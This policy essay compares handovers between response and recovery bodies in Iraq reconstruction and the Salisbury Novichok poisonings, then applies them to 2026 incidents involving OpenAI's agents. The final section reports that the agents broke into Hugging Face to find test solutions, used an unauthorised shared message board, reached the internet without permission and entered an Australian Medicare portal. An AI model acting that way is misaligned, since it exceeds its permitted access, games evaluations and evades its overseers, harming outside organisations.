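In early 2003, the President gave the Defense Department responsibility for both fighting the war in Iraq and rebuilding the country, although the failures there are often blamed on a division between Defense and the State Department. *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, whose office audited the American rebuilding programme, shows how Defense came to have both jobs.

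Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to hand power to Iraqis quickly and bring the troops home within months. At first he assumed another department, probably State, would handle governing Iraq after the fighting. Some senior State Department officials expected the commitment to last years. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, warned President Bush that Iraq would shatter like "a crystal glass". They still disagreed when the invasion began.

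Meanwhile, several groups planned separately. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) prepared relief and reconstruction. A Defense Department team worked on oil, and the Treasury worked on banks and the currency. The State Department consulted Iraqi exiles. At Central Command, which would run the war, two majors who also had other duties planned the postwar phase. The planners prepared for the worst possible humanitarian crisis but only for the easiest possible reconstruction. In 2002 USAID officials privately predicted a $90 billion rebuilding effort over three to five years, but could not have interested their superiors in a plan of that size. In April 2003 the head of USAID said publicly that the American share would be $1.7 billion.

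On 20 January 2003 Bush gave the Defense Department responsibility for all postwar work and created the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA) within it. Jay Garner, a retired general who had led a relief mission in northern Iraq in 1991, became its head. Powell agreed because the State Department had too few people for the job. Rumsfeld's argument for the arrangement resembles the case for a single AI agency. He argued that one chain of command would make the transition from combat to rebuilding smooth and avoid the split between soldiers and civilians that had troubled Bosnia and Kosovo.

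Garner had eight weeks before the war and began without a desk or a telephone. Other agencies could lend him staff but did not have to, and few did. He had 167 people when he left for Kuwait on 16 March.

Garner's rivals were often in his own department. A month before ORHA existed, the military's Joint Staff had set up a task force, JTF-4, as the intended postwar headquarters. Central Command welcomed neither group. JTF-4's commander took his first pads of paper from displays at a trade show in the Officers' Club. Another Pentagon office had been planning for postwar Iraq since 2002, but Garner learned of it by chance, just before the invasion. Powell told the White House that it had set up two chains of command. Officials there denied it, then checked and found that he was right.

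In February Garner brought all the agencies together for the first time, at a two-day rehearsal. According to the notes, there were too few troops to secure the main cities, let alone police them. General Tommy Franks, who led Central Command, had recommended 160,000 combat soldiers, whereas the standing war plan called for half a million troops in all. A Justice Department official proposed sending 5,000 international police advisers, but nobody planned to deploy them. Everyone in the room could therefore see the shortage, but it remained. When Garner told Rumsfeld that rebuilding might cost billions, Rumsfeld replied that he was "sadly mistaken" if he expected the United States to spend even one billion.

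Putting fighting and rebuilding in one department did not produce one plan. Barnett could fairly say that a department built for war had given rebuilding whatever time and people were left over. But the same department had done better in Kuwait, which recovered quickly after the 1991 Gulf War, largely thanks to the US Army Corps of Engineers and private contractors. American and Kuwaiti officials had planned that work before the country's liberation. Kuwait was a much easier case because it had a friendly government to plan with, but it suggests that planning early can matter more than which institution does the planning. Many of the best details in *Hard Lessons* come from interviews with people who had reputations to protect, although the meeting notes and the dates support the main points.

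The Treasury also did its part well in 2003. It had the narrow task of keeping the currency stable and the banks working, and it knew how to do it. Its officials planned to pay Iraqi civil servants and pensioners from seized Iraqi assets until a permanent system was ready. The Special Inspector General judged that they succeeded in the chaotic months after Saddam Hussein's fall.

### Two handovers in fourteen months

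ORHA reached Baghdad on 21 April 2003. Within weeks the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), a new body led by former ambassador L. Paul Bremer, replaced it. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction's *Learning From Iraq* (2013) calls this the most controversial of the early decisions.

When the CPA took over from its predecessor, it did not keep to plans that Bush had already approved. In March he had approved only a light purge of members of Saddam's Ba'ath party, to keep experienced administrators in their jobs. He had also approved Garner's proposal to put Iraqi soldiers to work on reconstruction, in units of 200. The CPA's first two orders were to purge the party and disband the army, which the Special Inspector General says added to the chaos.

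The CPA also had too few staff. It needed at least 1,200 and had about a third fewer throughout. Some agencies sent people for only three months, so turnover was constant. Its contracting office opened with three contracting officers and had 50 a year later, half the number it needed. In November 2003 Congress provided more than $18.4 billion for reconstruction, but the CPA had barely begun to spend the money when it closed in June 2004. It relied on Iraqi money instead, and directed $14.1 billion from a development fund, most of it to Iraqi ministries and the Kurdish regional government for salaries, pensions and running costs.

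In May 2004 Bush moved responsibility for reconstruction to the State Department, but the Defense Department kept the contracts. When Zalmay Khalilzad, who became ambassador in 2005, wanted to end contracts that paid companies their costs plus a fee, he had to ask the Defense Department to end them. The two departments' staffs answered to different superiors with different aims, and projects suffered.

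*Learning From Iraq* tries to establish who was in charge by looking at who controlled the money. Defense controlled the contracting for $45 billion (87%) of the roughly $52 billion in five major funds. It also had more than 170,000 people in Iraq at the peak. Defense directed the programmes that accounted for more than 75% of the money, USAID almost 15% and State less than 10%. From 2004 State was formally the lead agency, but it could do little unless Defense agreed.

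The Americans built facilities without always training Iraqis to run them. At one health centre, inspectors found American-funded equipment unused because nobody had taught the staff to operate it. In 2007 the embassy still had no lead office for strengthening Iraqi institutions, and its officials said they lacked the legal authority to combine the agencies' work. The Americans also transferred many finished projects without the Iraqis formally accepting them, so an engineer could count a power station as complete even though the ministry that was supposed to maintain it had never agreed to take it.

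By 2012 the reconstruction programme had cost American taxpayers about $60 billion, including over $25 billion for training and equipping Iraqi security forces. The Special Inspector General estimated that at least $8 billion, about 13% of the total, was wasted. Fraud accounted for relatively little of the waste. At least 719 people died while working on reconstruction. Divided responsibility does not explain all of these losses, since insurgents blew up what engineers had built and better organisation would not have prevented that. But the American mission also had a problem of organisation, because in mid-2005 its projects could not be matched to the contracts that paid for them.

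### Soldiers and civilians side by side

The Americans did better when they combined fighting and rebuilding. In November 2005 Khalilzad opened the first Provincial Reconstruction Team in Iraq, in which soldiers and civilians worked as one unit. In 2007 General David Petraeus and Ambassador Ryan Crocker embedded 15 of these teams in combat brigades. By the time the last of the extra brigades left in July 2008, daily security incidents had fallen to their 2004 level and Iraqi civilian deaths by 75%.

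It is hard to say how much of this the joint teams achieved, because more than 25,000 extra troops arrived in the same period. The Americans also put about 100,000 former insurgents and militiamen, mostly Sunni, on a payroll, and the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr declared a ceasefire. The Special Inspector General credits Petraeus and Crocker with an integration that their institutions could not manage on their own. That gives little reassurance that their successors could do the same. Audits of the provincial teams also found that success depended chiefly on who led them.

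Combat units also did a good deal of rebuilding. Under the Commander's Emergency Response Program, battalion commanders oversaw thousands of small civil projects. Jim Marshall, a former congressman and Vietnam veteran, told the auditors that the programme helped commanders build relationships with local people, which reduced casualties. This counts against Barnett, because a separate aid force would have taken those relationships away from the soldiers they helped protect. But Marshall also said the money should not have gone to large infrastructure projects, and the auditors agreed. A battalion commander may be a good judge of which street needs a well repaired this month, but that is different from knowing how to run a power station for twenty years.

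### Attempts at a permanent rebuilding body

Rumsfeld wrote to the auditors in 2008 that he had long worried that the government lacked "a standing capability" for reconstruction. His former policy chief, Douglas Feith, said the United States had improvised nearly every such project since the Second World War. By then, officials had tried several times to fix this.

In 2004 the State Department created a Coordinator for Reconstruction and Stabilization. In 2005 a presidential directive, NSPD 44, gave State the lead, and Defense Department Directive 3000.05 made stability operations a core military task. Each directive was sensible by itself, but together they gave State the authority and required Defense to keep the capacity, a division that had been the problem in Baghdad since 2004. Congress later wrote the coordinator's role into law, and State set up a bureau for conflict and stabilization.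 In 2013 the Special Inspector General still found "serious imbalances and insufficient interagency coordination".

He proposed a single US Office for Contingency Operations and attached a draft bill to *Learning From Iraq*. Between crises the office would watch unstable countries, write plans, train staff from other agencies and run exercises. When the President declared a stabilisation and reconstruction emergency, he could let the office's director coordinate the whole federal effort and order any agency to help, even without repaying its costs. Garner had no such power and could only ask for staff. The bill also provides for a dedicated fund, special purchasing rules and an inspector general. The director would have to report each project's costs to Congress every quarter.

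The President would decide when the emergency began and ended, and ordinary agencies would take the work back as conditions returned to normal. This would make the handover a formal step, as it is when British police pass a contaminated site to a local council. The bill's weakness is that the director would report to both the Secretary of State and the Secretary of Defense, so a dispute like the one between Powell and Rumsfeld would reach the new office directly, and only the President could settle it. The inspector general's diagnosis is credible because he saw many failures of coordination at first hand, but he had no example of a successful single office to compare them with.

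### Objections, and Barnett's replies

The most serious objection to having one force fight and another rebuild is that the two jobs overlap in time. In Iraq the worst violence came years after the army had won the conventional war. In the spring of 2004 worsening security raised the cost of some projects by up to 20%, and that summer the ambassador began moving money from water and electricity to the police and army. With two forces, somebody must decide which one leads in a town where insurgents have just returned.

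Barnett replies that the SysAdmin would enter while the Leviathan was still advancing, with Marines to protect it and ships and aircraft that could serve either force. This deals with the danger to aid workers, but Barnett thereby concedes much of the objection, because a rebuilding force with its own Marines is a second army, and the two would need a common commander whenever they shared a city.

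Separation could also make the fighting more destructive. A force that leaves as soon as it wins has little reason to spare a bridge that another force will have to replace. Barnett saw this and said the Leviathan must fight in a way that makes the SysAdmin's work easier, but he did not explain what would make it do so. The planners of 2002 and 2003 addressed the problem through an interagency group on humanitarian needs, which worked with aid organisations on a list of hospitals, power plants and other civilian sites that the military should not bomb. The list worked because the people who cared about the hospitals could reach the people choosing targets before the war started. In 1991, by contrast, American bombing had badly damaged Iraq's refineries.

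The other difficulty is money. A rebuilding force is easy to cut in quiet years, because few voters notice its absence until the next war. Daniel Sukman, a US Army strategist, reviewed American operations since 1980 and found that they had mostly taken place where Barnett's theory placed them. But in 2015 he doubted that the country could afford two forces, and suggested that the existing one rank its missions region by region. *The Strategy Bridge*, a post on Barnett's website that quotes Sukman at length, calls the split an "inescapable reality" that the military can embrace or try to ignore, which does not answer Sukman's point about cost.

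Barnett's talk had given a fuller answer. Reformers kept telling him that new technology would make war cheaper, so he would fund the SysAdmin force from the savings. The force would have few quiet years because it would do most of the military's everyday work. Reservists would join if the government was honest with them about the job, much as most American firefighters serve without pay. His points about recruitment and practice are reasonable, but the budget is harder because the generals who would lose the money have a say in where it goes. Barnett joked that when he warned Pentagon officials in the 1990s that they were buying the wrong military, they agreed and invited him back the next year to remind them.

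Other countries might share the cost. Barnett (2009) argued in *Great Powers* that much of the world had in effect outsourced the Leviathan's job to the United States, which let China, Japan and South Korea grow through exports without an arms race. They could afford to supply more of the SysAdmin. But a country that is already protected has little reason to start contributing, and most of the countries the United States asked for help in Iraq waited to see whether the effort would succeed.

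Barnett was writing about armies, so applying his split to AI is an inference. His argument that fighting and rebuilding suit different people applies fairly well, since stopping a cyberattack and restoring a hospital's records also require different people. His budget argument applies less well, because he proposed to pay for the SysAdmin with savings from a very rich Leviathan, and no government has an AI response force of that size to draw on. Garner had eight weeks to build an organisation before the war, which was far too little. After a cyberattack by an AI system, a hospital might need help the same day, so the rebuilding team would already have to exist, with staff, money and legal powers.

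## Police response and council recovery: the Salisbury poisonings

Garner knew that a war was coming in Iraq, but most emergencies come without warning, so under British procedure the rebuilding team starts work while the response is still under way. A chemical weapons attack tested that procedure in 2018. On 4 March, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer living in the English city of Salisbury. They used a Novichok, one of the nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s. Skripal and his daughter Yulia survived. Nearly four months later, in Amesbury, seven miles from Salisbury, poison that the attackers had thrown away fatally injured Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to the Skripals.

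### How the lead passes from police to council

Two groups share the work. The police usually chair the strategic coordinating group, which runs the response, and the local council usually chairs the recovery coordinating group, which runs the rebuilding. The lead passes from one to the other in five steps:

1. The strategic group takes charge of the response. In many emergencies this lasts only hours or days, according to the Cabinet Office's *National recovery guidance*.
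2. The recovery group starts work early in the response. Its chair also sits on the strategic group, under guidance from the College of Policing (2013).
3. The chairs of the two groups agree on criteria for the handover.
4. Once events meet the criteria, the strategic group agrees a time, and the lead passes formally to the council.
5. Recovery goes on until services are back to normal and the people affected have what they need. The UK government's guidance on recovery allows for this to take months, years or even decades.

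The suggested criteria come from a template for local recovery plans. In substance, they require that responders have contained the emergency and it is unlikely to flare up again, that the measures to protect the public are working, and that the recovery group is established and has the means to take over. The police can therefore keep the lead after the danger has passed if the council isn't ready. The last criterion is meant to prevent what happened in Iraq, where the Coalition Provisional Authority took over without enough staff.

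The UK government's *Handover sheet* also allows for a handover in stages, with the strategic group releasing one site after another. The Cabinet Office's *National Recovery Guidance* (2007) includes a suggested handover certificate. A certificate prevents one kind of gap in responsibility, because neither side can later say it thought the other was in charge.

Putting the recovery chair on the strategic group helps manage the reciprocal dependence that Thompson described. Before the handover, a police commander who wants to keep a shopping centre closed for another week hears how that will affect the shops, and the council hears why the police want it closed.

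None of this is binding in itself, because the Cabinet Office's *Emergency Response and Recovery* (2013) is non-statutory guidance that accompanies the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The UK government's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2023) is based on the principle that local services handle most emergencies, with a lead department in central government for those that need one.

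### Who led in 2018

| Date | Event | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Sergei and Yulia Skripal collapse in central Salisbury | Wiltshire Police, later with counter-terrorism police |
| 7 March | Officials tell the public that the risk to them is low | The Chief Medical Officer, the Metropolitan Police and Public Health England |
| 11 March | Officials advise people who visited certain places to wash their clothes and wipe their belongings | The Chief Medical Officer and Public Health England |
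| 12 March | The Prime Minister tells Parliament that the poison was a Novichok | The government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, which identified it |
| 17 March | Investigators identify Skripal's front-door handle as the place where he touched the poison | Counter-terrorism police |
| April | Clean-up begins | The environment department (Defra), with military teams and Wiltshire Council |
| 30 June | Dawn Sturgess and her partner, Charlie Rowley, fall ill in Amesbury | Ambulance crews and Wiltshire Police |
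| 4 July | Officials first advise the public not to pick up unknown objects | The Chief Medical Officer |
| 8 July | Dawn Sturgess dies | |
| 1 March 2019 | Defra announces the end of the clean-up | Wiltshire Council, for the remaining recovery |

The last column simplifies what happened. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025), which gives the findings of the public inquiry Hughes chaired, describes a complex network of organisations involved in one job, telling the public what to do. Public Health England had the main responsibility. It ran its own response group, took advice from a committee of scientists called SAGE, and advised the Chief Medical Officer, who sometimes co-chaired SAGE. It also had to work with the hospital, the ambulance service and two police organisations, and the local police had their own coordination group.

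The network took a week to produce its first practical advice. Up to 500 people might have visited the pub and the restaurant where the Skripals had been. Officials considered telling them to do nothing unless they felt ill, to wash their clothes and wipe their belongings, or to burn everything they had with them. SAGE recommended washing and wiping as a precaution. Officials agreed to this in principle on 9 March, then spent two days arranging helplines and websites.

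The advice was sensible but poorly received. Officials gave the figure of 500, the most people who could need the advice, to reassure the public, but some took it as the number in danger. Residents also wondered why they could walk freely through a city where clean-up workers wore full protective suits. Chris Whitty, who chaired SAGE at the time, later said that the advice "didn't land brilliantly well". A faster announcement might have helped, but only if someone had been available to answer the public's calls.

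### Twelve sites and twelve handovers

Defra planned and oversaw the clean-up. The SWLEP Growth Hub's *Wiltshire Council report that clean up work underway in Salisbury* lists Defra's advisers as the defence laboratory, Public Health England, the health department, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry of Defence also supplied the specialists who did much of the work. Defra's chief scientific adviser chaired a separate group that checked the science.

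Defra's *Clean up work completed in Salisbury* (2019) counts nine cleanup sites from the Salisbury attack and three from Amesbury. Around 190 Army and Royal Air Force personnel, helped by contractors, worked on them over 11 months. BBC News' *Salisbury declared decontaminated after Novichok poisoning* (2019) reports that military teams spent 13,000 hours on the work and quotes a general calling it "the longest running" operation of its kind on British soil.

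The sites returned to use one at a time. According to Inside Wiltshire's *Bourne Hill cleaned as part of Salisbury’s recovery programme*, the first four were two ambulance stations, a building at Bourne Hill and the Maltings shopping centre, near the bench where the Skripals collapsed. At the Maltings, Defra decided when the decontamination was complete, and the UK government let Wiltshire Council decide when to reopen the site. This is a good division of work because government scientists can judge whether a surface is clean, but the council is better placed to know whether shopkeepers and their customers are ready to return. The council also wants its city centre open again, so having Defra judge the decontamination spares it something like the promotion-safety conflict.

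Some sites required a further step. Military teams cleaned the Boots pharmacy in Amesbury, government scientists checked their work, Defra handed the building to the council, and the council handed it to Boots. Each organisation knew when its part in the reopening had ended.

The last site was Skripal's house in Christie Miller Road. A brigadier quoted in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2019) said its handover effectively ended the main military contribution. Alistair Cunningham, who chaired the recovery group, said in Inside Wiltshire's *Salisbury declared decontaminated* that the short-term recovery work was complete. The council still had to renovate the house.

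Specialists kept removing the nerve agent for most of a year after the council's recovery group had begun taking sites back, although this sounds like work for a response body. The British procedure can cope with this overlap because it allows different sites to be at different stages, as long as everybody knows which stage each one has reached.

### The bottle

The site-by-site method works only for known sites. The attackers had left behind a small bottle of Novichok in a box labelled as Nina Ricci perfume. Charlie Rowley often searched bins for things to use or sell. At about half past ten on the night of 11 March, he went to a police cordon in Salisbury and complained that the police were stopping him from earning his living. Rowley found the bottle at some point, possibly before that night. He couldn't give a consistent account of where, but Hughes thinks it likely that he found it within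 a few days of the attack. On 30 June he gave it to Dawn Sturgess, who sprayed it on her wrists.

Officials had considered the danger that somebody would find discarded nerve agent by accident. On 9 March, Public Health England's response group noted that it was moving towards telling the public not to pick up unidentified containers. On 15 March, a health department official finished a worst-case scenario that included such a find as one of three possibilities. But officials did not give the warning until after the poisonings in Amesbury.

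Hughes concludes that they probably decided against it. A health official told a government reviewer in June 2018, before anyone fell ill in Amesbury, that they had agreed to prepare for more patients but "not to stoke panic". They had also assumed that the assassin was acting "professionally".

He finds the decision reasonable when judged without hindsight, for several reasons. It seemed unlikely that trained officers would leave such a poison where a stranger could find it. A warning would have suggested that nerve agent might be anywhere, and frightened people could have overwhelmed the hospitals and the police with reports. It was also unclear where a warning should apply. If the attackers had thrown anything away, it could have been in Salisbury, along the railway to London, in London itself or near an airport.

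Sturgess's family disagrees, saying in a statement published by the law firm Birnberg Peirce that the advice should have come earlier. It is hard to judge how much difference that would have made, because Rowley had probably found the bottle before any warning could have reached him, and Hughes thinks it impossible to know whether Sturgess would have remembered the advice months later. But the officials who decided against it didn't know that. The case for warning people seems better than Hughes allows, at least in Salisbury, where the attackers had certainly been and people were already worried. However, a warning confined to Salisbury might have made people elsewhere feel safer than they were.

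### A decision without a record

Hughes is more critical of the failure to write the decision down. He says Public Health England should have kept the record because it had the main responsibility for advising the public. Without one, he had to reconstruct the decision from minutes, emails and interview notes more than six years later.

The missing record also misled the government at the time. In July, Dame Sally Davies, the Chief Medical Officer, told the public not to pick up unknown objects and said she had given the same advice in March. She believed she had, but this was the first time she had given it. The Home Secretary repeated the mistake to Parliament, and Public Health England repeated it to the World Health Organization.

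Several institutions therefore believed that one of them had already done the job. This misunderstanding lasted even though the officials were in regular contact. The number of meetings may have made it worse, since people can easily misremember a suggestion raised at several meetings as something they agreed on.

The handling of the worst-case scenario also went wrong. The original request for it went to Public Health England, with the health department coordinating the work. Instead, a health department official wrote it and advised that few people should see it. The person who was supposed to contribute for Public Health England told the inquiry that she never saw it.

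It was also unclear who should judge how likely somebody was to find more poison. Sir John Aston, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, who co-chaired some of SAGE's meetings, said that scientists could not answer that question. Hughes accepts this but says that somebody still had to confront the question. The police knew most about the attackers, the scientists about the poison and the health officials about the public, so a sound answer needed all three.

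### What the police kept to themselves

The police did not give Public Health England details of the routes the two attackers had taken to, from and around Salisbury. They also withheld the fact that the men had stayed at a hotel in east London, and that investigators had found Novichok in the room.

Hughes defends the secrecy. The investigation could have exposed an attack by a foreign state, whose spies would want to know what the police had found. Information also becomes hard to control once a few more people have it. The details would have done little to help find the bottle, because there were gaps in the camera footage of the two men and the remaining poison could have been anywhere in a large area, or not in the country at all.

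This argument is persuasive about the outcome but less so about the procedure. The police could not know how useful their information would be to the health officials without asking at least one of them. Nick Gent, the senior medical adviser at Public Health England, said the police had not sought his advice on the covert investigation. Telling one medical adviser who was bound to secrecy would have carried some risk, but much less than telling a whole agency.

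The police also failed to share information that was no longer secret. An opiate overdose and nerve agent poisoning can look alike, and the first people to reach the Skripals thought the pair had taken drugs. In March, the national centre for chemical and similar threats, part of counter-terrorism policing, issued a note on nerve agent symptoms. The note went only to specialist advisers and commanders, and it did not warn that the symptoms could be mistaken for those of an opiate overdose. Hughes finds that police officers could and should have received advice about this risk once the attack was public knowledge.

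In Amesbury, the paramedics who treated Rowley suspected nerve agent, but the police gave priority to their own view that drugs were involved. Hughes thinks the police should have asked the paramedics why they suspected nerve agent. The paramedics were a second reviewer, as described in an earlier section, and caught what the police had missed, but this helped little because the police did not listen. Neither patient was worse off as a result. Doctors at the hospital kept an open mind, and one managed to find a testing device, one of two the hospital had received after the first attack in March. They used it to test Sturgess's blood.

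### The replies to the inquiry

The government made a statement to the House of Commons on 4 December 2025, the day the inquiry published its findings. In the statement, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry*, the government too blamed the two attackers for recklessly throwing the bottle away.

The local services focused more on their own work. Wiltshire Police now pass on specialist advice about chemical hazards to front-line officers, hold better joint exercises with other agencies, and record urgent discussions between emergency services on officers' body-worn cameras, according to Hello Rayo's *Wiltshire Police issue apology to Dawn Sturgess's family following final inquiry report*. The recordings should help to establish who decided what, which Hughes had trouble doing, but they will not cover a meeting of officials in London, where the most important record was missing.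 The exercises are useful practice, but they will teach little about a handover if they end when the last patient reaches hospital. An exercise could instead begin on the day the police hand a site to the council, and have a new patient fall ill that evening.

Wiltshire Police said they accepted all the inquiry's recommendations, but The Independent reported that the family complained the inquiry had made none. Hughes says the services have already corrected the shortcomings in training, but a written recommendation on keeping records would have made it easier to hold Public Health England's successor to account.

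### An American handover

The American plan for radiological accidents has a narrower handover. The Energy Department leads federal radiation monitoring at first, and the Environmental Protection Agency later takes over the same work. In Britain the main work changes along with the leader, as the police hand over to a council that will reopen shops and repair houses.

Leadership should change hands because monitoring may go on for years. That is ordinary work for an environmental agency, but it would keep an emergency team from preparing for the next accident. After the handover, residents may wrongly think that the radiation has changed if the second agency measures in different places or reports in different units. The two agencies therefore need to standardise their methods before any accident.

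### When nobody can tell that the danger is over

Both handovers depend on physical evidence. Military personnel took 5,000 test samples in Salisbury and Amesbury, according to Forces News, and the results gave Defra grounds to declare a site safe. Nerve agent does not copy itself, so it could spread beyond the twelve contaminated sites only if a person or an object carried it.

An attack by an AI system may leave nothing comparable to sample. After an intruder gets into a hospital's network, engineers can restore the servers and find no sign of it for a month, yet still not know whether it has gone or is waiting with another way in. Containment is even harder to confirm if someone has copied a dangerous model's weights, because no search can prove that there isn't another copy. The criterion that the emergency is contained and unlikely to flare up again could then remain unmet for years.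 The response body might never hand over, or might do so by claiming that the criterion had been met without knowing that it had.

This differs from Salisbury only in degree, since the bottle was also a hidden remnant. By the end of June, the authorities had spent months making known sites safe, but the deadliest object was in an Amesbury flat that nobody had identified as a site. It helped that the response could start again. After the Amesbury poisonings, several agencies began a second operation, called Fortis, to protect the public and find anyone else who might have touched the poison, while the rebuilding of Salisbury continued.

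After an AI-enabled attack, it would be sensible for the response body to hand over one system at a time, as Defra did with its sites. A hospital could then reopen its records office while engineers still distrust its laboratory network. The certificate for each system could state what the engineers had checked and what they could not rule out. It could also name in advance the signs, such as a stolen password being used again, that would put the response body back in charge. Otherwise the two bodies might argue during a second attack about who should lead.

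It is less obvious who would take over from the response body. In Salisbury, Wiltshire Council led the recovery. It knew the city and would still be there in ten years. An attack through a widely used model might damage hospitals in thirty counties and several countries at once, and no council could lead the recovery in all of them. Each hospital could restore its own records, but somebody would have to decide which hospitals got the few available specialists first. The rebuilding body would probably have to be national, with local groups doing most of the work.

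## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Two break-ins in 2026 tested this kind of arrangement on a small scale. In both, AI agents broke into an outside organisation's computers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was running the agents internally and says it did not intend them to attack anyone. The damage was slight compared with an attack on a hospital, but someone still had to notice the intrusion, trace it, warn the victim and decide when the agents could run again, and OpenAI did most of this itself.

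### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test, so they broke in to look for them. They ran code on 41 of the server processes behind its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

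| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads to an internal server that agents have compromised | OpenAI takes the server offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
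| 16 July | The public learns of a security incident at Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is safe | OpenAI |
| 19 July | A third alert | OpenAI investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts containment | OpenAI |
| 21 July | The public learns that OpenAI's models were involved | OpenAI |
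| 25 July | All training and use of the research model stops | OpenAI |

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence linking the agents to the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The attack had ended a week earlier. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July in a post whose title described the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident.

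Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. Six weeks later, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of those messages. This happened under a single line of command, which supporters of a single AI agency expect to get warnings to the person who has to act on them.

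### Investigators on the company's premises

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also asked METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had shared an unauthorised message board.

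OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Redwood's investigator, Greenblatt (2026), also notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined that period. It excludes the 27 June decision to let the test continue and the response to the 5 July alert. The investigators could therefore examine what the agents did during the attack, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the days when its staff might have prevented it. That account is fairly candid, and METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. But a company whose staff had made a worse mistake could have limited the investigation to the same period.

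METR argued afterwards that a thorough investigation would need much more access. According to The Decoder, this would include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Narrower investigations could come first to give the public the basic facts quickly.

### The Medicare portal

The second break-in to become known happened before the first. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia). It retrieved both public and non-public files. The files held general statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

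It took 98 days for the Australian public to hear of this:

- For about 55 days nobody knew. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a search of old test and training runs that followed the Hugging Face attack.
- OpenAI then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It wrote on 10 September to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- The news took nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute.
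- Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, announced the breach five days later, on 24 September.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the government's response hour by hour, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's message arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it the following afternoon, a Friday, during their daily check. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

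The agency sensibly checked the report first, because that inbox also receives hoaxes. But with one telephone call on Friday, it could have told the cyber coordinator that it had an unconfirmed report from OpenAI. The coordinator would then have known to ask OpenAI whether its agents had entered any other government systems. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

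Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his testimony that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical people. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. OpenAI now says it will notify victims before it fully understands an incident. The week before the hearing, it had told the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours, so a month's delay was evidently not technically necessary.

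### The American rule for major cyber incidents

If a foreign spy had attacked Hugging Face, the American government would have had a ready-made division of labour. President Obama set it out in July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41, which covers "significant" cyber incidents. These are incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to the country's security, foreign relations or economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. The directive divides the federal response by function:

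1. Threat response means pursuing the attacker. The Justice Department leads, through the FBI, which gathers evidence, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to stop them.
2. Asset response means helping the victim. The Department of Homeland Security leads, now through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which gives technical help and looks for others at risk.
3. Intelligence support helps both of the other two. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

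A private company that suffers an attack remains in charge of its own recovery. For a significant incident, the US government can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which coordinates the lead agencies and dissolves when the work is over. Each agency keeps its own powers. In December 2020, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed such a group after Russian spies entered government networks through SolarWinds software.

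The three kinds of work go on at the same time, so there is no handover like the one in Salisbury. The agencies must balance the investigation against the victim's need to get back to normal. They know which agency does what, but they still have to negotiate when the two aims conflict.

Federal planning was still based on the directive's division of work in December 2024, when CISA published a draft of a new national response plan. But in August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced a reorganisation that would scale back the centre that has the intelligence role under the directive.

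Here is how the work of July 2026 compares with the directive.

| Work | Lead under the directive | Who did it in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue and stop the attacker | FBI | OpenAI |
| Help the victim | CISA | Hugging Face helped itself, with information from OpenAI after 20 July |
| Explain the attacker's behaviour | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | OpenAI, later METR and Redwood |
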